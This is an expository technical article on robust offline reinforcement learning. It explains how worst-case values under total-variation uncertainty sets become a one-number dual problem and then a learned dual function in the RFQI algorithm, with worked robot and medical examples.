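# Learning worst-case values in robust reinforcement learning: dual functions, empirical risk minimisation and Rademacher bounds

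## What is the worst-case value, and why is it hard to learn from data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The standard theory assumes that the agent will later work in the environment that produced its training data. Robust reinforcement learning instead looks for behaviour that still earns a good reward when the environment differs from the training one in the most damaging way within stated limits. Its central quantity is the worst-case value, which is the lowest expected value of what follows an action, over all the environments within those limits. Finding it means solving a small optimisation problem for every combination of situation and action, usually with data from only one of the environments. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues,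 2022) combines these problems into one, choosing the function that best fits a dataset, and builds an algorithm called Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI) on it.

### A robot in a simulator

Suppose engineers train a walking robot's controller in a simulator because falls damage real hardware. At each moment the robot is in a state s, such as a list of joint angles and speeds. The controller picks an action a, a set of motor torques, and receives a reward r(s, a), here a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the robot moves forward. The simulator then draws the next state s' from a probability distribution P(·|s, a). The model is the collection of these distributions, one for each state and action. The states, actions, rewards and model make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

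A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, the total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value function of a policy gives the expected total from each starting state.

The Bellman update can be repeated to find the optimal values. It starts from any function f(s, a), a guess at the total discounted reward if the robot takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Each update replaces f(s, a) with r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')], where V(s') is the maximum of f(s', b) over actions b, and the expectation is over next states s' drawn from the model. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the optimal values. The optimal policy takes the action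 with the highest optimal value in each state.

All of this assumes the model is right. Panaganti and colleagues list ways in which a simulated robot can differ from the real one: sensor noise, action delay, friction, mass, terrain, weather and lighting. The problem also arises in medicine. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) give the example of a treatment policy for hospital A when the only records come from hospital B.

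### A set of models in place of one

The field still uses the robust Markov decision process, a framework set out by Iyengar (2005) and by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Satia and Lave had already studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The framework keeps the states, actions and rewards but replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a collection of models that might be true. Most authors build the set around a nominal model P°, the one that generated the data. For the robot, P° is the simulator. The set contains every model within a distance ρ, the radius, of P°.

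RFQI measures this distance by total variation. For one state and action, the total variation distance between P and P° is

½ Σ |P(s'|s, a) − P°(s'|s, a)|, summed over next states s'.

Because of the factor of one half, ρ is the amount of probability that one may move between next states. Moving probability from one state to another changes two terms of the sum, so without the half each move would count twice. Yang and colleagues, among others, leave out the half, so their radius for the same set is twice as large.

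Imagine that the robot takes a long stride, and that three things can happen.

| Next state | V(s') | Probability under P° | Probability under the worst model, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Stumbling | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On the ground | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under the nominal model, the expected value of the next state is 7 + 1.2 + 0 = 8.2. A budget of 0.1 does the most harm when it moves 0.1 of probability from the best outcome to the worst. This lowers the expectation to 6 + 1.2 + 0 = 7.2, which is the worst-case value of the stride. If the budget exceeded 0.7, the upright outcome would have no probability left to move, and the rest would have to come from stumbling.

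The robust objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward when each policy is evaluated under the model in the set that is worst for it. This max-min problem is commonly pictured as a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an imaginary adversary, often called "nature", then picks the model.

How large ρ should be depends on what the set represents. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, were concerned with estimation error. P° is estimated from a finite sample, and the set is a confidence region around it that shrinks with more data. For the robot, running the simulator longer does not close the gap between simulator and hardware, so choosing ρ requires a judgement about the real world that cannot be made from the dataset.

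Robustness can also reduce the reward a policy earns under the estimated model. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the technical report that preceded the article, compares robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop a process. With uncertainty sets at 95% confidence (based on relative entropy, another way of comparing distributions), the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one under the estimated model, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, and they cover three simulation runs.

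### Why the adversary must choose separately for each state and action

With an arbitrary uncertainty set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves this using a route problem. The states are the points of a network, and only the starting point gives a reward. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the links to keep the walker away from the starting point for as long as possible, under a constraint that ties together the choices at different points. The return reaches its lowest conceivable value exactly when some round trip visits every point once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

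The difficulty comes from the constraint that links the points. Rectangularity removes links of this kind by requiring the uncertainty set to be a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. The adversary's choice for one pair then doesn't limit its choice for any other. The total variation set above has this form when every pair has its own budget ρ.

Rectangularity makes a recursion possible. The return from a state and action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Since the adversary's choice at the present pair doesn't restrict its later choices, the worst-case value of each next state s' is the same however the robot got there. One can therefore compute those values first, then minimise over the distribution for the present pair alone. Grand-Clément also proves a converse. If such a recursion gives the right answer for every reward function,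 starting distribution and discount factor, then the uncertainty set, together with all mixtures of its members, must be a product at least across states. This weaker form, s-rectangularity, still permits links between the actions available in one state. RFQI uses the stricter form, in which the adversary also chooses separately for each action.

The assumption can fit badly. Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is one third whatever the proportion, but a rectangular adversary may use a different composition of the urn at each step. With 15 blue balls at the first step and 45 at the second, the chance of "not green" is 0.5 and the chance of red after that is 0.4, so the overall chance of red is 0.2, which is impossible for any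 single urn. Similarly, the robot's friction coefficient is one unknown number that affects every state, but a rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery in one posture and sticky in the next, so the resulting policy guards against combinations that cannot occur.

The adversary described above may change the distribution each time the robot returns to the same state and action, whereas real physics mostly stays the same. Iyengar proved that for a stationary policy, one that always applies the same rule in the same state, the worst-case value is the same whether the distribution can change between visits or must stay fixed. This result only covers repeated visits to one state-action pair, so an unknown that many pairs share, such as friction, is still a source of excess caution.

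### The robust Bellman operator

The recursion has a compact form. For a candidate value function f, the robust Bellman operator T gives

(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min E[V(s')],

where the minimum runs over all distributions for the pair (s, a) within distance ρ of P°(·|s, a), and V(s') is again the maximum of f(s', b) over actions b. The only change from the ordinary update is the minimum. If the long stride earns a reward of 1, the ordinary update assigns it 1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.38 and the robust update 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48. A cautious short step worth 8 under every model in the set would lose to the stride in the first calculation and win in the second.

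Like the ordinary update, T brings any two different candidate functions closer together. If they differ by at most d everywhere, then under any one model the expected values of the next state differ by at most d, and so do the minima over a common set of models. After discounting, the gap is at most γd. Applying T repeatedly therefore converges to the same function, the optimal robust value, from any starting point. If γ = 0.9 and we start from zero, the error falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds, on the scale of 0 to 10.

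Each round requires one minimisation per state and action, which Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, called the "inner problem". When the nominal model P° is known and the states fit in a table, planning is largely a solved problem. On an inventory problem with 200 states, Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, reported that an ordinary update took 0.04 seconds and a robust one took 1.1 minutes with a general-purpose solver, but only 0.6 seconds with a specialised method. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one. The problem becomes difficult when P° is unknown and there are too many states to list.

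### Learning values from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot experiment and must learn from a dataset of N recorded steps (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, sᵢ'), each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) follow some data distribution μ, which depends on who or what controlled the robot during data collection, and the next states come from P°. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, observe that most robust methods assume either a large offline dataset or a generative model. The generative model is the stronger assumption, since it is a simulator that one can query at any state and action.

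The method for learning from such data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which underlies most supervised learning. It takes a class of functions and a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and picks the function with the lowest average loss on the sample. For example, suppose we want to predict battery drain from distance walked, and three trips of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres used 2, 3 and 7 per cent of the charge. Suppose also that the class contains only three rules, in which drain equals distance times 1, times 2 or times 3. Their average squared errors are 6, 0.67 and 4.67, so ERM picks the second rule. The goal is a low expected loss on new trips, which the sample average only estimates. The excess loss is the gap between the expected loss of the chosen function and the lowest attainable expected loss. A richer class can lower the attainable loss, but it also gives ERM more opportunities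 to pick a function that fits the sample by chance.

Squared error has a property that makes it useful here. With unlimited data and a rich enough class, the function that minimises it is the conditional mean, the average outcome for each input. Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline method, uses this to imitate the ordinary Bellman update without knowing the model. ("Q" is the customary letter for a value that depends on both state and action.) Given the current candidate fₖ, the method finds the next one by least squares over a class F:

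fₖ₊₁ = the f in F that minimises Σᵢ ( rᵢ + γ Vₖ(sᵢ') − f(sᵢ, aᵢ) )²,

where Vₖ(sᵢ') is the maximum of fₖ(sᵢ', b) over actions b. The first two terms in the bracket form the regression target, and one recorded step is enough to compute it. A single target is noisy, since the robot happened to stay upright or happened to fall. Its conditional mean given the state and action is exactly the Bellman update of fₖ, though, and least squares aims at that mean. The method then recomputes the targets with fₖ₊₁ and fits again. Each round is an instance of ERM, and similar states share information through the function class, so no state needs to occur twice in the data.

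### Three obstacles

Replacing the expectation with a worst case breaks this scheme, and Panaganti and colleagues trace the damage to three sources.

All the data come from the nominal model, P°. In the simulator's records, the long stride leaves the robot on the ground one time in ten, but the worst-case value is an average in which this happens two times in ten. If the learner knew both distributions, it could reweight the records by the ratio of their probabilities, a technique called importance sampling. The learner does not know P°, so it does not know the set around it either. Even if it did, the weights could be very large for rare outcomes, which would make the estimates erratic. A total variation set also contains models that send the robot to states that never follow the stride under P°, and the data contain no records of those states to reweight. RFQI avoids reweighting by using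 duality to write the worst case as an expectation under P° alone.

Every state and action also needs its own minimisation. A robot with 12 sensor readings, each rounded to 10 levels, has a trillion states. Each minimisation requires the whole distribution of next states for its state-action pair, but a large dataset typically holds at most one recorded next state per pair. Yang and colleagues analyse the direct remedy of sampling every pair many times, estimating its distribution and planning with the estimates. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the number of states, which rules the approach out for a robot like this one.

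The last difficulty is the regression target, because the worst-case value depends on the whole distribution of next states, which a single recorded step does not determine. Computing a worst case for each recorded next state as if it were certain, then averaging the results by least squares, can overstate the value but never understate it, because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution. For the stride, with ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves a tenth of the probability to the ground, where the value is zero, so each record contributes 0.9 times the value of its next state. The average is 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38, but the correct figure is 7.2. More data will not remove the difference, and overstating the worst case is the wrong kind of error for a method meant to be cautious. A sound target therefore needs at least an approximate solution of the inner problem before the regression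 starts. Each round then has two errors, one from that solution and one from the fit, and both affect the targets of the next round.

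## How does the search over models become a search for one number?

If a million next states are possible, the inner problem for one state and action is a search over a million probabilities. Convex duality replaces it with a search over a single number η, the dual variable, and the only expectation left is under the nominal model P°. In the formulas below, E[·] is the average over next states drawn from P°, and E_P[·] is the average over next states drawn from another model P.

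### Duality for a family of distances

Total variation belongs to a family of measures called φ-divergences. For each next state s', let L(s') = P(s'|s, a) / P°(s'|s, a) be the likelihood ratio, the factor by which P multiplies the nominal probability. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the φ-divergence of P from P° is E[φ(L)], which is zero when the two distributions agree. Setting φ(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation.

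The duality theorem concerns the highest expectation of some quantity Z over all P with divergence at most ρ. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state it in this form:

max E_P[Z] = min over λ > 0 and η of { E[ λ φ\*((Z − η)/λ) ] + λρ + η }.

Here φ\*(y) is the convex conjugate of φ, the highest value of ty − φ(t) over all t ≥ 0.

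The proof, which Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, gives in full, uses Lagrange multipliers. An expectation under P is the same as a weighted expectation under P°, so E_P[Z] = E[L·Z]. The task is to choose L ≥ 0 to make this as large as possible under two constraints. The divergence E[φ(L)] may not exceed ρ, and E[L] must equal 1 so that the new probabilities sum to one. Multipliers turn the constraints into prices, λ for divergence and η for probability:

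E[ L·Z − λφ(L) − ηL ] + λρ + η.

Once the multipliers are fixed, the choice of L at one next state doesn't restrict its choice at another, so we can maximise inside the expectation, one next state at a time. The best ratio t at s' maximises t(Z − η) − λφ(t), and the maximum is λφ\*((Z − η)/λ), which is the term in the theorem. For any multipliers, the result is at least as high as the true maximum. The best multipliers give exactly the true maximum, because L = 1 everywhere strictly satisfies the divergence constraint. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a version for discrete distributions, which requires a positive radius and φ to be continuous at 1. Both conditions hold here.

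### The total variation case

We first need the conjugate of φ(t) = |t − 1|/2. The expression ty − |t − 1|/2 has slope y + ½ in t when t is below 1 and slope y − ½ when t is above 1.

- If y is above ½, the expression grows without limit, so φ\*(y) is infinite.
- If y is between −½ and ½, it peaks at t = 1, so φ\*(y) = y.
- If y is below −½, it falls from the start, so the best choice is t = 0 and φ\*(y) = −½.

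An infinite term cannot be part of a minimum, so Z − η may not exceed λ/2 at any next state. Within that limit, the expectation in the theorem becomes E[max(Z − η, −λ/2)]. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Since max(x, y) = (x − y)₊ + y, the expectation equals E[(Z − η + λ/2)₊] − λ/2. If we now rename η − λ/2 as η, the halves cancel and the problem is to minimise

E[(Z − η)₊] + λρ + η, subject to λ ≥ max Z − η.

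The multiplier λ now appears only in the term λρ, so the best choice is the smallest allowed value, λ = (max Z − η)₊, and substituting it eliminates λ.

The theorem is about a maximum, but the worst-case value is a minimum. The lowest E_P[V] is minus the highest E_P[−V], so we set Z = −V and replace η with −η. The highest value of Z becomes minus the lowest value of V, and the minus sign in front turns the minimum over η into a maximum:

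min E_P[V(s')] = max over η of { η − E[(η − V(s'))₊] − ρ(η − min V)₊ }.

Panaganti and colleagues reverse the signs in this formula, so they minimise over η. Because the best η gives the highest estimate of the worst-case value, a badly chosen η can understate that value but never overstate it, as long as the expectation is exact.

The search can also stay within a short interval. Panaganti and colleagues let η run from 0 to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), which is 200 if ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Once η is above every value of V, raising it by one unit adds 1 through the first term but subtracts 1 through the second and ρ through the third, so no η above the highest value, here 10, can be better. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, therefore stop at the highest possible total reward.

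The same formula is easier to picture if we write η − (η − V)₊ as the smaller of V and η. The objective is then the average of the values after capping them at η, minus ρ(η − min V)₊. Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, present the dual this way and credit it to Iyengar. Their formula has ρ/2 where it should have ρ, given that they define the distance with the factor of one half.

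### Why importance weights are not needed

The maximisation inside the expectation has replaced the importance weight, the unknown ratio L, with a known function of V(s') and η. For any fixed η, we can estimate the remaining expectation by averaging (η − V(s'))₊ over next states recorded under the nominal model. Duchi and Namkoong, who apply the same duality to prediction under shifted data, describe their method as importance weighting without a known target.

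The difference is largest for rare outcomes. Suppose the robot falls once in a thousand steps under P°, and the adversary can shift 0.1 of the probability and shifts all of it to falls. The probability of a fall rises from 0.001 to 0.101, so an importance-weighted average would count each recorded fall 101 times. With a few thousand records, one more or one fewer fall would change the estimate a lot. In the dual formula, no record contributes more than η, which is at most 10. The term ρ(η − min V)₊ accounts for the additional falls instead, and it doesn't depend on how often the robot fell in the data.

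But the derivation has a gap. A likelihood ratio is defined only where P° is positive, so the theorem covers only models whose next states are all possible under P°. The total variation set also contains models that give positive probability to other states. To cover these, Lu and colleagues mix P° with a small share ε of the uniform distribution, which gives every state a positive probability. They apply the duality result to this mixture and show that both sides converge to the right limits as ε shrinks to zero. The formula stays the same, with min V taken over all states. Under the ratio definition, the minimum would be taken only over next states that are possible under P°.

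### The lowest value and the fail state

That minimum is easy to look up in a table but hard to find in a large state space. When V is a function fitted over a trillion states, finding the minimum means searching all of them, including regions where no data constrain the fit. The lowest value among recorded states is easy to compute, but any error makes it too high, which raises the estimated worst-case value by up to ρ times the error.

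Sampling is a poor way to find an extreme. Shapiro's example is the sum of 100 independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The highest possible sum is 100, but it would take around 10¹⁴ draws to have a good chance of seeing a sum above 90.

Panaganti and colleagues avoid the search by assuming a fail state, a state that pays zero reward whatever the agent does and that it can never leave, under any model in the uncertainty set. Its value is zero. Since rewards are never negative, no state can be worth less, so min V = 0. RFQI starts from the zero function, and every exact update keeps the fail state at zero, so it is consistent to fix the candidate functions at zero there. The worst-case value is now

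max over η ≥ 0 of { (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V(s'))₊] }.

The assumption is natural for a walking robot, because a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up receives no further reward. Lu and colleagues construct a similar state for a warehouse. When the backlog of unfilled orders passes a threshold, their model stops tracking it and assigns the maximum cost from then on, which corresponds to zero reward. This modelling choice is reasonable if the business leaves normal operation at that point.

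The fail-state assumption is less natural when the agent can recover. A robot that gets up after a fall and keeps walking has no fail state, and neither does a heating controller that still earns some reward for comfort in its worst condition.

Lu and colleagues also show that a weaker condition is enough for the simplification: the lowest optimal robust value must be zero. In their two-step example, one state gives no reward, another gives a reward of 1, and the nominal model P° moves from the first to the second with probability exactly ρ. The adversary can change the model enough to remove that move, so the first state has a worst-case value of zero even though it is not a trap under P°. The condition suits tasks with sparse rewards, where most states give no reward.

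### The best η is a quantile

As η rises from zero, the first term grows at rate 1 − ρ, and the penalty E[(η − V(s'))₊] grows at a rate equal to the probability that V(s') is at or below η. The objective therefore rises as long as that probability is less than 1 − ρ, and it peaks at the smallest η for which P°(V(s') ≤ η) is at least 1 − ρ, which is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of V(s'). If the probability there equals 1 − ρ exactly, the objective is flat up to the next possible value of V(s'), and every η on the flat stretch is optimal and gives the same worst-case value.

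To see what the maximum is, order the outcomes from lowest to highest and keep the lowest 1 − ρ share of the probability, splitting an outcome if the cut falls inside it. Everything above the cut is worth at least η and adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty is then (1 − ρ) times the gap between η and the mean of the kept outcomes. Subtracting it from (1 − ρ)η leaves

worst-case value = (1 − ρ) × (mean of the lowest 1 − ρ share of outcomes).

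In finance, the mean of the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value at risk. Here the adversary moves probability ρ from the best outcomes to the fail state, where the value is zero. This leaves the lowest 1 − ρ share of outcomes, with total weight 1 − ρ.

### One state and action, worked both ways

Suppose that ρ = 0.2 and that, for one state-action pair, V(s') is 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the nominal model. The nominal expectation is 0.4 + 1.8 + 5 = 7.2. A fail state exists, but under the nominal model this pair never leads to it.

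The direct way to find the worst-case value is to work out the adversary's choice. The adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the outcome worth 10 to the fail state, which is worth 0. The outcomes worth 0, 2, 6 and 10 then have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the worst-case value is 0 + 0.4 + 1.8 + 3 = 5.2.

The dual calculation never changes the probabilities. It evaluates 0.8η − E[(η − V(s'))₊] for different values of η.

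| η | 0.8η | E[(η − V(s'))₊] | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.8 | 4.8 |

The objective is a straight line between these points, since its slope changes only at η = 2, 6 and 10. Its maximum is 5.2, at η = 10. The quantile rule gives the same η, because V(s') is at most 6 with probability 0.5, which is less than 0.8, and at most 10 with probability 1. The lowest 80% of outcomes consists of probability 0.2 at 2, 0.3 at 6 and 0.3 at 10. Their mean is (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 10)/0.8 = 6.5, and multiplying this by 0.8 gives the same maximum, 5.2.

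The dual variable η also measures how sensitive the worst-case value is to the radius ρ. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.21 moves another 0.01 of probability from an outcome worth 10 to one worth 0, which lowers the worst-case value by 0.1, or 0.01 times η. Once ρ passes 0.5, the outcome worth 10 has no probability left, η drops to 6, and further increases in ρ lower the worst-case value more slowly.

Robustness also acts as an extra discount. Lu and colleagues prove that, when the lowest value is zero, the worst case over the total variation set equals (1 − ρ) times the worst case over a different set. In that second set, the adversary can multiply each nominal probability by at most 1/(1 − ρ) and cannot add new next states. In the example, this limit is 1.25, and the adversary chooses the probabilities 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. If γ = 0.9, the update then multiplies future values by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,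 so no optimal robust value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, although a candidate function can still take the value 10.

### If no state is worth zero

Suppose there is no fail state, and the lowest value anywhere is the 2 in the example. The adversary then moves its 0.2 of probability from 10 to 2 and the worst-case value is 5.6. The simplified formula would still give 5.2. Shapiro derives the general rule for the highest expectation, and turned round for the lowest it is

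worst-case value = ρ × min V + (1 − ρ) × (mean of the lowest 1 − ρ share).

The simplified formula omits the first term, here 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If every state-action pair has the same radius and the adversary can send probability to any state, this term is the same for every pair. Omitting it from every update then lowers all the final values by γρm/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), where m is the true lowest optimal robust value. With ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and m = 5, the drop is about 2.4. The ranking of actions doesn't change, so exact calculation still finds the optimal robust policy, although it understates the value that policy guarantees. This does not hold if the adversary can use only next states that are possible under P°, because min V then varies from pair to pair.

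### One η for each pair

The formula gives the right answer only if all the records for a pair share the same η. If each record had its own η, the best choice would be the value of that record's next state, and the average would again overstate the worst case, giving 5.76 instead of 5.2 in the example. RFQI therefore learns η as a function of the state and action, so that similar pairs can share records.

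## How do many one-number problems become one problem over functions?

For one state-action pair, the worst-case value is the highest value of (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V(s'))₊] over all η. RFQI looks for the best η of every pair at once. It treats these numbers as the values of one dual function g, which assigns a dual variable g(s, a) to each state and action, and it judges g by a single average, the dual loss:

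L(g; f) = average over (s, a) from μ of { E[(g(s, a) − V(s'))₊] − (1 − ρ) g(s, a) }.

Here μ is the data distribution, and V comes from the current candidate value function f. The expression in braces is the negated objective for one pair, so a low loss means a high estimate of the worst-case value. From here on, L is the dual loss rather than the likelihood ratio from the duality proof.

This loss is easy to estimate, because it averages over pairs from μ and next states from P°, which is exactly how the dataset arose. A single recorded step (sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ') gives an unbiased estimate,

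(g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(sᵢ'))₊ − (1 − ρ) g(sᵢ, aᵢ),

and ERM minimises the average of these terms over the dataset. If ρ = 0.2, g(sᵢ, aᵢ) = 10 and V(sᵢ') = 6, for example, the record contributes 4 − 8 = −4. No pair has to occur twice. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on g, this is the standard loss for quantile regression, as one would expect when the best η is a quantile.

The original task was to minimise separately for each pair, whereas the dual loss is first averaged over pairs and then minimised. These two orders can give different answers, so we need a proof that they agree here.

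### Two pairs

Suppose the data contain two pairs equally often. Pair A is the pair from the earlier example, where ρ = 0.2 and V(s') is 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For pair B, V(s') is 4 or 8 with equal probability. The adversary moves 0.2 of pair B's probability from the outcome worth 8 to the fail state, so the pair's worst-case value is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4. The dual objective for pair B also equals 4.4 at η = 8.

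| η | Objective for pair A | Objective for pair B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

If both pairs must use the same η, the best choice is 10 and the average is 4.6. A function can take the value 10 at pair A and 8 at pair B, which raises the average to (5.2 + 4.4)/2 = 4.8, the true average of the two worst-case values. The dual loss of this function is −4.8, the lowest of any function.

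The same reasoning works for any finite number of pairs. For pairs numbered 1 to n, let μᵢ be the probability of pair i and hᵢ(η) its sign-reversed objective. The dual loss of a function g is the sum of μᵢhᵢ(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the value of g at pair i. Each hᵢ(gᵢ) is at least the minimum of hᵢ, so the loss is at least the sum of μᵢ min hᵢ. A function g attains this bound if each gᵢ minimises hᵢ. Minimising the average over functions therefore gives the same result as averaging the separate minima.

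The proof also shows that a function minimises the dual loss only if gᵢ is a best η for every pair with μᵢ above zero. If the objective is flat at its peak, gᵢ can be any η in the flat stretch. A pair with μᵢ = 0 adds nothing to the loss, so the minimiser can take any value there. For example, if the records never show the robot jumping on ice, minimising the dual loss doesn't determine the function's value for that pair.

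Panaganti and colleagues assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, however large, so this short argument is enough for their setting. But they rely on a general theorem that also covers continuous quantities such as joint angles.

### The interchange theorem

With infinitely many pairs, choosing the best η separately at each one could produce a function too irregular to have an average. Theorem 14.60 in Rockafellar and Wets's book *Variational Analysis* (1998) gives conditions that prevent this. Write x for a pair (s, a) and h(x, η) for its sign-reversed objective. The theorem states that

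inf over g in 𝒳 of ∫ h(x, g(x)) μ(dx) = ∫ [ inf over η of h(x, η) ] μ(dx),

where 𝒳 is a space of functions and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum when there is one. Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021), in *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*, give the full statement. It requires 𝒳 to be decomposable, h to be a normal integrand, and at least one function in 𝒳 to have a loss below plus infinity. If the common value is not minus infinity, a function g in 𝒳 minimises the left side exactly when g(x) is a best η for μ-almost every x, meaning everywhere except on a set of pairs with probability zero.

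A space of functions is decomposable if we can take any function in it, overwrite that function on any measurable set of pairs with any bounded measurable function, and still have a function in the space. The space of all functions with a finite average absolute value, called L¹, has this property. Straight lines don't, since a line with one stretch overwritten is no longer a line, and neither do neural networks of a fixed size. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) gives a simpler test for probability distributions such as μ, under which any vector space of functions that contains all the bounded ones is large enough.

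The function h must be a normal integrand, which *Generalized Sequential Differential Calculus for Expected-Integral Functionals* (2020) defines as a function that is measurable in x and η together and lower semicontinuous in η for each x. Lower semicontinuity allows h to jump, provided that h takes the lower value at the jump. Without it, h could get arbitrarily close to a low value that no η attains. Panaganti and colleagues define normal integrands more narrowly, as functions continuous in η. Their objective meets this stricter condition too, because (η − V(s'))₊ has kinks but no jumps.

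The paper's use of the theorem has a small gap. It only allows dual functions with values between 0 and 2/(ρ(1 − γ)), and this space is not decomposable, since replacing part of a function with another bounded function can give values outside the interval. The conclusion still holds because a best η always lies between 0 and the highest value of V, so a best function in the whole of L¹ can be chosen to stay inside the interval.

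Decomposability is sufficient for the interchange but not necessary. Chancelier and colleagues also discuss an exact condition due to Giner. Any finite list of functions from the class can be merged into a combined function that uses the best one at each pair. The interchange holds exactly when, for every such list, the lowest loss within the class is no higher than the loss of the combined function. Constant functions fail this condition in the example, because switching between the constants 10 and 8 gives a loss of −4.8, but no single constant gets below −4.6.

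### Where rectangularity comes in

The proof assumes that the value of g at one pair doesn't affect the loss at another, which is true only because each pair has its own budget ρ. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) makes the same point for a variant that penalises the adversary for distance instead of setting a fixed limit. There, rectangularity leaves the dual variables of different pairs unconnected, so one function can represent them all.

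Suppose instead that the adversary had one budget for both pairs, with the distance averaging at most 0.2. It would move 0.4 of pair A's probability away from the outcome worth 10 and leave pair B alone. The expected values would be 7.2 − 4 = 3.2 for pair A and 6 for pair B, with an average of 4.6.

That is also the best average with a constant g. The two match because λ is the multiplier on the divergence constraint in the duality proof, and a shared budget gives all pairs the same λ. When the lowest value is zero, the best η at every pair equals λ. A constant dual function therefore solves the problem with a shared budget, in which the adversary can concentrate its changes where they do the most damage. With separate budgets the adversary can't do this, and the dual function has to vary from pair to pair.

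### Earlier uses of the same exchange

The proof of the duality formula also relies on an exchange of this kind, moving a maximum over likelihood ratios inside an expectation so that it is taken separately for each outcome. Panaganti and colleagues cite Shapiro, as well as Duchi and Namkoong, as earlier users of the exchange theorem. In that earlier work, no function remains after the exchange. Duchi and Namkoong end up with two numbers, λ and η, for the whole dataset because they want one worst-case average rather than one for each input.

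A version with one worst case per input appeared in medical statistics. Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, studied records in which doctors may have chosen a treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down. They wanted a lower bound on how well untreated patients with characteristics x would have done under the treatment, assuming hidden factors change the odds of treatment by at most a factor Γ. Finding the bound separately for each x is hard when patients have more than a few recorded characteristics, so they fitted one function θ(x) to the treated patients by minimising a squared error that counts overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates.

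Suppose half of the treated patients with a given x recover (scored 1) and half do not (scored 0). If Γ = 2, the best θ balances ½(1 − θ) against 2 × ½θ, which gives θ = 1/3. A direct calculation agrees, since the adversary may weight failure twice as heavily as recovery, which lowers the recovery rate from one half to one third. Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that the minimising function is unique except on a set of x with probability zero, the same limitation as in the interchange theorem.

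Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to sequences of decisions in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. They assumed that hidden factors influence only one decision and fitted a lower bound as a function of the patient's history up to that point. Bounding every possible sequence of later actions separately would require a number of fits that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Five decisions with eight possible actions each would require 8⁵ = 32,768 fits. Their method averages over the later actions and needs only one fit for each action at the affected decision, which is eight in this example.

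The method was tested on a simulation of sepsis treatment by comparing a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that does not. The learned bounds separated the two policies up to Γ = 5.6. A simpler bound, which reweights every outcome by the most damaging factor allowed, stopped separating them at Γ = 1.75. The simulated data had a true Γ of 5, so only the learned bounds were tight enough to separate the policies at that value.

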